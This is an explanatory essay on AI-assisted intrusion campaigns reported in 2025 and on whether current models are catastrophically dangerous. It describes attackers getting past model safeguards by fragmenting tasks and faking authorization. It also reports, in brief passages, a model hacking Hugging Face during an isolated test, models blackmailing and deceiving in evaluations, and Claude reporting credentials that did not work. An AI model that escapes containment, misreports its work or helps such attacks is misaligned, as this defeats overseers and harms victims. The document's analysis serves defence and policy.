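# AI-assisted cyber intrusion campaigns reported in 2025 and the judgment that current AI models are not catastrophically dangerous

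## How a network intrusion works and what a coding agent can do in one

An AI-assisted intrusion is a break-in to a computer network in which the attacker uses an AI model for part of the work. AI developers began publishing accounts of such break-ins in 2025. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who used the company's AI programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from organisations and extort them. Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed a spying campaign against roughly thirty organisations to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the same tool. Many researchers who take the risks of AI seriously nonetheless judge that current models are not catastrophically dangerous, meaning roughly that they do not enable an attacker to cause mass casualties or economic damage on that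 scale. Assessing whether the campaigns count against that judgment requires knowing what a break-in consists of and which parts of it a model can do.

### The stages of an intrusion

Orrin Marine is an invented company that makes navigation equipment for ships and employs 600 people. It has a website, an email service and a gateway that staff use to log in from home. A few hundred laptops and servers behind the gateway hold the payroll, customer contracts and engineering drawings.

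The intruder first chooses a target. A spy might pick Orrin because it supplies a navy. A criminal has probably never heard of Orrin, but finds its gateway by scanning the internet for a particular vulnerable device. The intruder then does reconnaissance, which means gathering information before the break-in. They list the machines Orrin exposes to the internet, work out which software and versions those machines run, and collect employees' names and email addresses. Much of this information is public.

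An intruder can get into a network in several ways. Phishing may trick an employee into typing a password into a fake login page. A programmer may have left a working access key in code that anyone can download. Or the gateway may have a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as logging in without a password. (The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also counts weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as vulnerabilities.) Software flaws can enter a system at any stage from design to deployment, according to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of such flaws.

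An exploit is the code or procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch to fix it. Orrin then has to install the patch, and attackers race to use the flaw against everyone who has not yet done so. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not know about, or that attackers exploit before a fix exists, so even a diligent company has nothing to install. Most of the attacks in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases up to August 2026, were of familiar kinds: stolen credentials, unpatched devices at the edge of the network, exposed services and phishing, although zero-days get most of the attention.

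Suppose the intruder is now on one laptop, with the rights of one sales clerk. Those rights allow little, so the intruder next tries to steal credentials, which are the passwords, keys and login tokens held in browsers, configuration files and the machine's memory. With an administrator's password, the intruder can go from a clerk's access to control of the whole system, a step called privilege escalation. A careful intruder also creates a spare account to get back in after Orrin changes the stolen passwords.

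The intruder uses the credentials to move from machine to machine, which is called lateral movement. The US cyber-defence agency CISA notes that intruders may bring their own remote-access software or use legitimate credentials with tools already built into the network, and that the second method may be stealthier. At Orrin, the second method would look like an administrator doing routine work. Along the way, the intruder finds the file server with the drawings and the database with the payroll, decides what to take, and copies it out, perhaps to an ordinary cloud storage account. This copying is called exfiltration.

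The last step depends on who the intruder is. An extortionist writes to Orrin's directors and threatens to publish or sell the files. Ransomware gangs traditionally encrypted the victim's machines and sold back the key, but the criminal in Anthropic's August 2025 account left the machines unencrypted and relied on the threat of exposure. A spy keeps the access for as long as possible without contacting the victim, and may pass it to another team.

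If Orrin discovers the break-in, its investigators will look for indicators of compromise, which are traces such as an internet address, a domain name or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Other companies can search their own records for the same traces. Anthropic published attackers' internet addresses and domains alongside its 2026 cases. Such lists go out of date, and AI can make this happen sooner. One Russian espionage group in those cases had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until the products no longer did.

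### ATT&CK, the catalogue of methods

Investigators need shared names for what intruders do so that they can compare break-ins. Most take the names from MITRE ATT&CK, a free catalogue maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE (2026) calls its own catalogue a "global gold standard", and the description is close to accurate, since CISA, Google and Anthropic all describe attacks in its terms. The catalogue grew out of a research project on catching intruders already inside Windows networks. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the project needed a record of real attackers' behaviour to test its sensors against, and work on one began in 2013.

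An ATT&CK tactic is the reason for an action, a technique is the way of doing it, and a procedure is how a particular attacker carried out the technique. At Orrin, "credential access" is a tactic, extracting passwords from a laptop's memory is a technique that serves it, and doing so with one particular program is a procedure. MITRE gives the tactics no fixed order because intruders change their goals as they go, and a single intrusion may not include every tactic. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, another common model, divides an attack into ordered phases, as the tour of Orrin did.

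The version in force since October 2026 has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for corporate networks and cloud services, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Analyses that use older versions count 14 tactics because MITRE did not split "defense evasion" into separate tactics for hiding and for disabling defences until April 2026.

MITRE's catalogue entry on the September 2025 espionage campaign breaks the operation into about two dozen techniques, from scanning for vulnerabilities to creating a backdoor account, and briefly describes how the attackers used Claude Code for nearly every one. The entry should not count as independent confirmation, because MITRE compiles the catalogue mainly from published threat reports and mostly restates what others have found. The techniques can also fit the reported details loosely. For example, MITRE files the attackers' testing servers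 under a technique for hijacking other people's machines, whereas Anthropic had called them only "dedicated penetration testing systems".

A list of techniques also doesn't show how an attacker links them together. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, sorted the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned into ATT&CK's categories. They gave the espionage group the highest possible risk score, although it had used 30 techniques and several actors they rated low-risk had used more. The group differed from the others because an AI agent chained the steps together, and ATT&CK had no entry for this at the time. The October 2026 release added techniques that concern AI.

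### From chatbot to coding agent

A chatbot only returns text. An intruder at Orrin can paste in the results of a scan and ask what they mean, but must then run each suggested command, copy the output back and ask again, so the intrusion moves only as fast as the person works.

A coding agent is an AI model that writes and runs code and uses software tools over many steps towards a goal. The user states the goal, and the model replies with a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run a program. Software on the user's computer carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then makes its next request, and this loop continues until it reaches the goal or somebody stops it. Programmers use coding agents to fix bugs. The agent runs the tests, reads the error, edits the code and runs the tests again. Claude Code, which Anthropic sells for such work,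 runs in a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer. The loop is not specific to programming, so an agent that can run a test suite can also run a network scanner.

Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 80% had misused Claude Code, a coding agent. Most still wanted help with preparation, with 560 using a model to work on malware and only 54 using one for lateral movement. Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail to classify them, so the proportions may not hold for attackers in general.

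An attacker can build a framework around the agent, which is software that gives a model its tools, its memory and a sequence of tasks. (Guru and colleagues call it scaffolding.) The memory can be just a set of files. The extortionist of 2025 kept standing instructions in a file that Claude Code read with every interaction, and the espionage group's framework had Claude record discovered services and stolen credentials in structured notes so that work could resume after a break. Because a model can handle only so much at once, a framework splits "get into Orrin" into small jobs and gives each to a separate copy of the model. One copy maps the gateway, another tests passwords, and a third sorts the payroll files.

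The tools usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to other software. A small program called an MCP server gives the model a standard description of what a tool does, what input it needs and what it returns. Any model that works with the protocol can then use the tool. Businesses also connect their systems to AI this way, and *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes MCP as a rapidly adopted standard. In the espionage campaign, Anthropic found MCP servers that let Claude run commands on remote machines, operate a web browser, analyse code and check whether an exploit had worked. The tools themselves were overwhelmingly free and ordinary, such as network scanners and password crackers, and the group's own programming went into connecting them. Others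 can now avoid that work, because anyone can download frameworks such as PentAGI, which reproduce much of the same system.

### The same work with permission

Every one of those tools also has a legitimate use. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report what they find. A tester hired by Orrin would scan the gateway, try an exploit, collect passwords and move between machines just as the intruder did, and might type the same commands. Unlike the intruder, the tester would have a contract that specifies which systems to attack and on which dates.

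This is what people mean when they call security tools dual-use, and it makes it hard for an AI developer to decide which requests its model should carry out. A request to run a scan does not show whether Orrin has agreed to it, and a user who says Orrin has agreed may be lying. Both of the 2025 attackers lied about authorization. The extortionist claimed in an instruction file that the work was security testing under official support contracts, and the espionage group posed as employees of legitimate security firms. The group's framework also gave Claude the attack in pieces, each of which, Anthropic wrote, "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Refusing all such work would make these lies useless, but it would also turn away the people who defend networks for a living.

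According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models now block some activity outright, such as ransomware development or mass data theft, while a Cyber Verification Program lets defenders continue riskier dual-use work. Verification helps only as long as a person's role stays the same, which it doesn't always. One attacker in Anthropic's 2026 cases claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted.

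### Who sees what

Suppose the intruder at Orrin used a coding agent. The model's developer can examine the requests, the model's replies and the tool output sent back to the model, because the model has to receive a payroll database to sort it. These records can show an intrusion in close detail as it happens, but they cover only the use of the developer's own product. "We only have visibility into Claude usage," Anthropic wrote of the espionage campaign. The developer can't see the steps the intruder did by hand, the jobs given to another company's model or what happened to the files after the theft. A model's account of its own progress is also weak evidence, since Claude sometimes reported obtaining credentials that did not work.

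Orrin, or the incident responders it hires, has the other half of the evidence. They find a login at three in the morning from an unfamiliar address, a new administrator account, and a large transfer to a storage service. They can establish what the intruder took, which the developer may only be able to infer. But a stolen password leaves much the same trace whether a person or an agent typed it, and the exchange between intruder and model never crossed Orrin's network. MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) states that the target cannot see much of this activity, and advises defenders to watch related stages such as first access instead.

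Stolen accounts also make the developer's half of the record less reliable. An attacker who steals a company's access key for an AI service gets free computing, and the activity appears under the company's name instead of the attacker's. One politically motivated hacker in Anthropic's 2026 cases worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. An attacker who downloads an openly released model and runs it on private hardware leaves no record with any developer. The two halves can be combined when a developer warns victims and shares information with the authorities, as Anthropic did in 2025, but outsiders usually see only one half at a time.

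Partial views also explain why companies use different labels for the same group. Anthropic gives each actor it investigates a GTG number, short for "Generative Threat Group". The extortionist of 2025 is GTG-2002, and the espionage group is GTG-1002, which apparently became GTG-10002 when the 2026 report adopted longer numbers. Anthropic links its GTG-20006 to the Russian group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. That group was long known as APT29, until Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) renamed it ICE RELIC in July 2026. Google cautions that exact matches between such names are rarely possible, because no two organisations see the same activity. A GTG number covers activity on Anthropic's services that its investigators attribute to one actor, and identifying the government or gang behind that actor requires separate evidence.

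## What it means to judge current AI models not catastrophically dangerous

A researcher who says current AI models are not very dangerous may mean any of four things. The first is that the models do no harm. The second is that they give attackers only modest uplift, meaning that an attacker achieves little more with AI than without it. The third, which people who study the models' behaviour often mean, is that a model is unlikely to do something dangerous of its own accord. The fourth, which may be all that someone worried about power grids means, is that the models cannot yet cause a catastrophe or enable a person to cause one.

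Evidence for one of these claims may not bear on another. A model that never acts against its user's wishes can still help that user rob a hospital, and a model that helps thieves a great deal may be useless for shutting down a power grid.

### Who holds which claim

Hardly any specialists claim that current models are harmless. Even *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, opens with criminals who were already using Claude. Juraj Jánošík, head of AI at the security company ESET, told Transformer that such misuse was "not really hypothetical". The article responded to Anthropic's August 2025 report and apparently came out before November, since it does not mention the espionage campaign.

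John Halstead, a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in the same article that catastrophe was not yet a realistic prospect. He pointed first to the cost of past attacks. NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017, may be the most expensive cyberattack in history, and it cost about $10 billion. Other very large attacks have usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Halstead also doubted that the models of the time could break into critical infrastructure on their own, because doing so takes many different kinds of work, much of it in systems the attacker has never seen before.

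Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, told Transformer "I'm not worried", but his claim was tentative and mainly about uplift. He said attackers and defenders were both experimenting, and nobody knew what the net effect would be. When people had told an AI to break into a network by itself, the results were "not zero, but they're not great", though he expected them to improve.

Citations of Schneier as a sceptic should include the date, because his view changed. In October 2025, Schneier, Adkins and Evron wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI agents rivalled and sometimes surpassed elite human hackers, though they called their forecasts of what would follow speculation. By July 2026, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier no longer held that the results were poor and described models that could hack into networks,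 steal data and deploy ransomware with little detailed direction.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called current models low-risk in September 2026. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave in accordance with human goals and values.) According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, he was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company and accused it of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Hubinger agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He worries about systems that become able to improve themselves, and he does not think today's models are such systems. His two judgments are therefore consistent, and neither is an estimate of how much Claude helps people carry out cyber intrusions.

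The same caution applies to Anthropic's formal ratings. Maxwell reports that in August 2026 the company rated as "low" the risk that its AI would autonomously carry out research and development with catastrophic results, though it was less confident of this than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration". That rating covers what an AI might do by itself, not what a criminal might do with it. It therefore offers little reassurance about the 2025 intrusions, in which people chose the victims and directed Claude to attack them.

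A model with a low rating can still misbehave. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that was supposed to isolate it. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems. The developers are also rating their own products, although a company that only wanted to reassure its customers would be unlikely to employ a head of alignment science who talks publicly about extinction.

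### How large a catastrophe has to be

Halstead's claim depends on what counts as a catastrophe, and published definitions differ by a factor of at least a hundred. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company handles the worst risks from its models, defines "severe harm" as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safety measures also address many smaller harms.

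That definition may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was coming. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an assessment of the new model Astra, still applied the framework and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 text.

California sets a much lower threshold. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

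The law narrows this to harm from a single incident, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, and the incident must be of a listed kind. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarizes the list as uplift for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, autonomous crime, and loss of control. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* includes cyberattacks among the autonomous crimes.

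Whether the 2025 campaigns were "catastrophic under SB 53" depends on the word "autonomous" as well as the size of the loss. People directed both campaigns. Even if the espionage group had done $2 billion of damage, a lawyer could have argued that the incident fell outside the definition because humans supervised the AI. The Hugging Face break-in, which no person ordered, fits the listed kind of incident much better, however much damage it did.

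NotPetya's $10 billion cost is ten times California's figure, though some of it may have been lost business rather than property damage. It is only about a twentieth of $200 billion, the least that OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" can mean. The worst cyberattack on record was therefore plausibly large enough to count as a catastrophe by California's standard, but far too small by OpenAI's. Halstead called it significant but not world-changing, which is closer to OpenAI's standard. The claim that current models could not help cause another NotPetya is much stronger than the claim that they could not help cause twenty at once.

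OpenAI uses both thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and European law, counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. It also notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer framework in May 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

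The newer document also sorts models into three tiers by cyberattack ability. A model in the lowest tier may already give material technical help to live operations that use known methods, and OpenAI's examples include "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations". A model in the middle tier can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The top tier is for a model that can produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a single high-level goal.

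A company can thus place a model in its lowest tier and still expect criminals to use it against several organisations at once. The tiers measure what a model can do, not whether people or property have suffered "severe harm". For the same reason, OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra's cyber capability in September 2026 does not mean that anyone suffered severe harm.

### Why researchers expect the danger near human level

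The reasoning about misuse starts from existing defences. The most secure networks defeat the best human hackers. An AI with the skill of an average criminal can multiply average crimes, but the defences that keep that criminal out of a well-guarded power grid will also keep out the AI. Halstead told Transformer that a world in which AI could break into the most secure systems was "very close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work).

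To guard against harm from a model's own conduct, developers have people, or a weaker model they trust more, check its work for mistakes and deception. This works as long as the checkers can tell good work from bad. Once the model is much more capable than its checkers, it may do things they can't evaluate, and any attempt to deceive them would be more likely to succeed.

Several researchers make this point in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, apparently published in early 2026. Jan Leike of Anthropic describes present work as alignment "on easy mode", because the models are not yet superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, expects many methods to break down once models are "qualitatively very superhuman". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks trouble is especially likely as systems become more powerful than humans, because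 the range of things they could do then widens sharply. Self-improvement makes this worse, because a system that can do AI research could help build its successor, and people might have little time between a model they can supervise and one they cannot.

This argument is mostly about systems that did not exist when these researchers made it, so experiments on weaker models can test it only in part. Existing models have blackmailed, deceived and cheated in tests designed to elicit such behaviour. This shows that the behaviour is possible, but it is harder to infer how a much stronger model would behave under real supervision.

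Some specialists have become less worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He reasoned that AI has improved smoothly, so developers can fail many times, survive, and learn from each failure. David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

AI may become dangerous at hacking before it reaches human level in general. Maxwell reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September 2026 that systems do not need to match humans at everything to be highly dangerous. Hacking is a likely area for models to advance early, partly because a computer can check whether an exploit works. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the field is entirely digital, with a tight feedback loop between training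 an AI and using it, and that some of AI's largest and earliest effects may therefore come there.

Halstead's phrase "very close to AGI" now looks less accurate than the rest of the argument. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI describes a model that can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That is close to the ability Halstead thought was distant, and it arrived about a year later.

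### The argument for the verdict

None of the researchers quoted so far sets out the whole case as a formal argument, but Halstead, Schneier and Jánošík supply most of its parts. Applied to the models of 2025, it has four premises:

1. Only harm above a threshold such as OpenAI's or California's counts as catastrophic.
2. AI has so far added speed and scale to methods of attack that people already knew.
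3. Human bottlenecks, model errors, safeguards and defenders limit the damage that this speed and scale can do.
4. No recorded loss from an AI-assisted attack reaches the threshold.

The conclusion is that these models were not catastrophically dangerous.

The first premise is a reasonable choice of definition, because calling every extortion a catastrophe would make the word useless for deciding what to worry about most. But a high threshold can almost guarantee the conclusion. No cyberattack in history, with or without AI, reaches OpenAI's figure, so we learn very little about AI from the fact that it has not caused a catastrophic cyberattack.

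The second premise fits Anthropic's cases, most of which involved familiar kinds of attack. But scale can change who gets attacked. Manheim's *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* describes targets that are "secure-by-apathy", meaning they have stayed safe because nobody bothered to attack them. A skilled intruder would not spend a week on a small dental practice with an old server, but an automated attack costing a few dollars in computing may well be worthwhile, and there are many such practices. Manheim expects automated attacks on these targets even if AI favours defenders in the long run.

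The judgment depends most on the third premise, because the second is reassuring only if something limits speed and scale, as several things did in 2025. Jánošík thought a model that could act without a human giving it a purpose was still far off, and the espionage group had to check Claude's output because some of it was false. Schneier told Transformer that defenders have an advantage in the long run because they can fix the flaws they find, though he called the interim "kind of scary". Whether he is right about the long run is an open question. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, considered how AI might change each, and found the field too varied for a simple verdict.

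The weakest part of this premise is safeguards, a developer's measures against misuse such as trained refusals, automated detection and account bans. Schneier argued in 2026 that safeguards will not hold for long, because people can run smaller open models on their own computers, where no company enforces refusals or watches for abuse. It is also unclear how good safeguards have to be. OpenAI requires safeguards for models with "High" capabilities to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the framework's 2025 version, calls that standard "super vague".

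The fourth premise is about the past, but SB 53 defines a risk, so a model could meet its definition before anyone is hurt. Past losses are good evidence about the future when conditions stay the same, but Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, denies that they have. She told Transformer that nobody has used language models this way before, so there is no database from which to estimate the risk, and "we might feel safer than we are". Her objection weakens Halstead's appeal to past attacks but does not refute it. NotPetya spread widely and was designed to destroy, yet the damage fell far short of $100 billion. Anyone who expects AI to cause much greater losses should be able to say what would be different.

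### The argument from successful breaches

Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*, published the week after Anthropic's announcement of November 2025, takes the opposite side. Its reasoning fits into premises too:

1. A state-linked group got into a small number of the organisations it targeted.
2. By Anthropic's estimate, AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work.
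3. The attackers got past the safeguards by splitting up the attack.
4. Models are improving fast, so the errors and the human supervision that slowed this group will soon slow attackers less.

The conclusion is that AI-driven attacks are already a danger, and that governments will respond too late if they wait for a catastrophe.

The first three premises concern one event and rest largely on Anthropic's account of it. If that account is right, they show that AI can do more than write phishing emails, but not that it is catastrophically dangerous, because the share of the work an AI does is separate from how much damage results. An AI could do 90% of the work in a trivial theft, and even copying all of a chemical company's files is different from causing an explosion at its plant.

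The fourth premise is a forecast that extends the argument from espionage to something worse. The article supports it with Anthropic's finding that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every six months, which is relevant. It also cites an IBM figure about organisations that lacked access controls for AI, but missing controls on a company's own AI tools are no evidence about attackers' use of AI. The forecast has done well on its main point, because Schneier's descriptions of what models could do changed within a year in the direction the article predicted.

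Both sides accept that the break-ins happened, that humans supervised them and that the model made mistakes. They disagree about how long those limits would last, and about whether "dangerous" should describe the damage so far or the trend. The first is a factual question. If humans do a smaller share of the work and the errors disappear while losses stay small, that would support Halstead's view that something other than a lack of capable attackers keeps cyber losses down. If losses rise quickly as the limits go away, that would count heavily against it.

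### Present harm and warning signs

A model can contribute to serious harm without being catastrophically dangerous. Suppose an extortionist uses a coding agent to steal the payroll and the drawings from Orrin Marine, the invented manufacturer, and the theft costs the company $5 million and exposes the bank details of 600 people. This is serious harm, meaning substantial damage to identifiable victims, even though it falls far below a statutory threshold. An attacker would have to do the same to 200 companies to reach $1 billion, and to 40,000 to reach $200 billion.

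Even the losses at the 200 companies might not meet California's definition, because they have to arise from a single incident. Many separate thefts could cost more in total than NotPetya without any of them legally counting as a catastrophe, so the absence of one huge event is weak evidence that total losses are small. But a single attack can reach thousands of companies if they all run the same vulnerable software, so AI's ability to find new vulnerabilities matters more to the risk of catastrophe than its ability to sort stolen payroll data.

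An incident is a warning, however much harm it did, if there is evidence that the AI supplied an ability that will grow, or that a safeguard failed in a way that will matter more when the model is stronger. A break-in that steals nothing may still show that a model can find its way through an unfamiliar network, which helps in judging the next model, while a very costly theft may be no warning if the AI only drafted the ransom note. The espionage campaign meets both criteria if Anthropic's account is accurate. The Council on Foreign Relations can be right about the importance of the campaign's few successful breaches even though they were not a catastrophe.

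Warnings are useful only if there is time to act on them. Garriga-Alonso's optimism about alignment depends on failures that people can survive and learn from. Véliz doubts that this is safe, since an early failure "can go really, very wrong". The intrusions of 2025 were survivable failures. In mid-2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about AI models that can hack autonomously. According to Schneier, most of their advice was what specialists had given for decades, but they added that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years".

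## The intrusion campaigns reported in 2025 and the evidence for them

Most of the public information about what the attackers did in the 2025 intrusions comes from Anthropic, which sells the model that both attackers used. Anthropic investigated both cases and decided what to publish. It described the steps of each attack in some detail but said very little about the victims.

### The extortion operation, GTG-2002

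Anthropic refers to GTG-2002 as a single cybercriminal and did not link the activity to a named gang or country. It wrote in August 2025 that the operation had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. This wording leaves it unclear how many of the 17 had a theft that Anthropic could confirm.

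The criminal attacked whichever victims turned out to be vulnerable. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-login gateways and sorted the results by country and type of equipment. Once the criminal was inside a network, Claude Code looked for the most important machines, such as databases and the servers that control everybody's logins. It extracted several sets of credentials and, during the break-in, advised the criminal on how to gain higher privileges and reach other machines.

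Claude Code also altered an existing tunnelling program for the criminal so that Microsoft's antivirus would miss it. Tunnelling programs carry an intruder's traffic through a network's defences. When the first attempts failed, Claude Code suggested other ways to disguise the program and wrote a replacement that did not depend on the original.

The stolen material came from victims including a defence contractor, several healthcare providers and a financial institution. It included Social Security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents subject to American arms-export controls. Claude Code sorted thousands of these records by their potential value. It then analysed each victim's finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted the victim's own figures and named the regulations the victim would have broken. The notes appeared on the victims' machines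 at startup.

Anthropic says in one place that the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay. Claude also drew up fallback plans to sell the data to other criminals or extort the individuals named in it. Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid.

It is hard to tell how much of this the criminal directed. In August, Anthropic wrote that the criminal's instruction file was only a guide and that Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. In November, comparing the case with the espionage campaign, Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop". These descriptions can both be true, but neither shows how often the criminal overruled Claude.

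The August report contains less evidence than it appears to. It reproduces an instruction file, a "profit plan" and a ransom note to a company with defence contracts, but Anthropic labelled all three "simulated". They illustrate the kind of material Claude produced, but their exact wording does not show what any victim saw. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a detector for this kind of activity and shared technical indicators with unnamed partners.

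### The espionage campaign, GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, one of Anthropic's automated systems flagged suspicious activity, and human investigators took over. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team (a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI models), testified to Congress that December that Anthropic caught the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The attackers were hard to notice because they split the work among many accounts and sent their traffic through a private network that hid its origin.

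The group targeted roughly thirty organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic wrote that its investigation had "validated a handful of successful intrusions", but did not give an exact number.

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, a human operator posing as a security tester chose a target and entered it into the framework. In the second, Claude did reconnaissance on several targets at once and kept separate notes on each. At one of the organisations the group broke into, Claude mapped the internal network and identified the databases and other valuable systems.

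In the third phase, Claude looked for a way in. In Anthropic's worked example, this took Claude one to four hours and the human operator two to ten minutes. Claude scanned the target and found a flaw that would let an outsider make the victim's server send requests on their behalf. It wrote an exploit, checked that it worked and produced a report. After the operator read the report and approved the attack, Claude used the exploit to get in and began exploring the internal network.

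In the fourth phase, Claude collected credentials, tried them on other systems and recorded which systems each one gave access to. The operators reviewed the credentials and decided whether Claude could enter particularly sensitive systems. In the fifth phase, Claude stole data. In another example from Anthropic, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied the account details and password data, created a backdoor account, downloaded the results and sorted them by their intelligence value. This took two to six hours of work by Claude and five to twenty minutes by a person. The sixth phase, documentation, took place alongside all the others, and Anthropic saw signs that the group later passed its access to other teams.

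In these examples, Claude tested the exploit before the operator approved its use, and downloaded the database before the operator approved the final selection of data. A person could still have stopped the operation at either point, but some of the intrusion had already taken place.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, replacing a team of about ten people, and that humans made "perhaps 4-6" decisions per hacking campaign. Claude reported credentials that did not work and presented some public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it reported.

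Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned the group's accounts as it found them, so some may have kept working for part of that time. It also warned affected organisations, contacted the authorities and improved its detection of cyber misuse. The public learned of the campaign on 13 November, about two months after the first alert.

### More ordinary misuse in the same year

Developers tend to publish the cases they consider new. Anthropic, for example, described its 2026 collection as "the most notable and novel" activity it had found rather than typical misuse. In most of the other hacking cases that developers reported in 2025, a person asked a model for advice or code and carried out the attack by other means.

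The case most similar to the espionage campaign is that of a Chinese actor in Anthropic's August report who spent nine months attacking Vietnamese targets. This actor used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics then in the ATT&CK catalogue, but as an adviser, programmer and analyst. Anthropic wrote that the actor "appears to have compromised" major telecommunications providers, government databases and systems for managing agriculture. If so, an attacker in 2025 could reach important national systems with AI in a supporting role, and the most automated campaign did not necessarily produce the most valuable results.

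Two malware cases in the August report are less dramatic but easier for outsiders to check, because some of the evidence exists outside Anthropic's own records. Anthropic provided no such evidence for either of the central campaigns. In one case, a seller in Britain, GTG-5004, offered ransomware kits on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to write the difficult parts without Claude. Anthropic reproduced the advertisements and gave the address of the seller's site. In the other, a Russian-speaking developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing it. The uploads came from Russia, Britain and Ukraine.

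Much of the rest was fraud. North Korean workers trying to earn money for their government used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at foreign technology companies. Anthropic classed 61% of their activity as ordinary front-end web development and 10% as interview preparation. Other criminals used the model to profile people whose browser data they had stolen, or to run romance scams. Automated checks also stopped one North Korean hacking group before it sent Claude any requests.

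In a different method, the malware itself queries a language model. According to Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, the Russian government-backed group APT28 was using such malware in June 2025. Ukraine's computer emergency response team named it LAMEHUG, and Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL. It looks like an image-generation program, but in the background it queries a model on Hugging Face for commands to gather information about the victim's computer and copy documents from it. Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, says this was the first time Google had observed malware querying a language model in a live operation.

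The technique was new but fairly modest. Malware authors normally write commands into the program, but here a model supplied them on request. The model did not choose the victim, find a way into the network or decide what to do next. It may have helped the attackers mainly by varying the commands, which makes them harder for security software to recognise. Google presented the technique as an early sign of what was coming rather than as a large advance.

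Google's other cases from that autumn look much like the Vietnamese case. A suspected Chinese actor asked Gemini, Google's model, for help with reconnaissance, phishing, moving through a network and extracting data. OpenAI's October 2025 report described similar activity. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that attackers used OpenAI's models to write basic prototypes of the software that sends instructions to infected machines, and that OpenAI considered these prototypes typical of low- to medium-quality malware.

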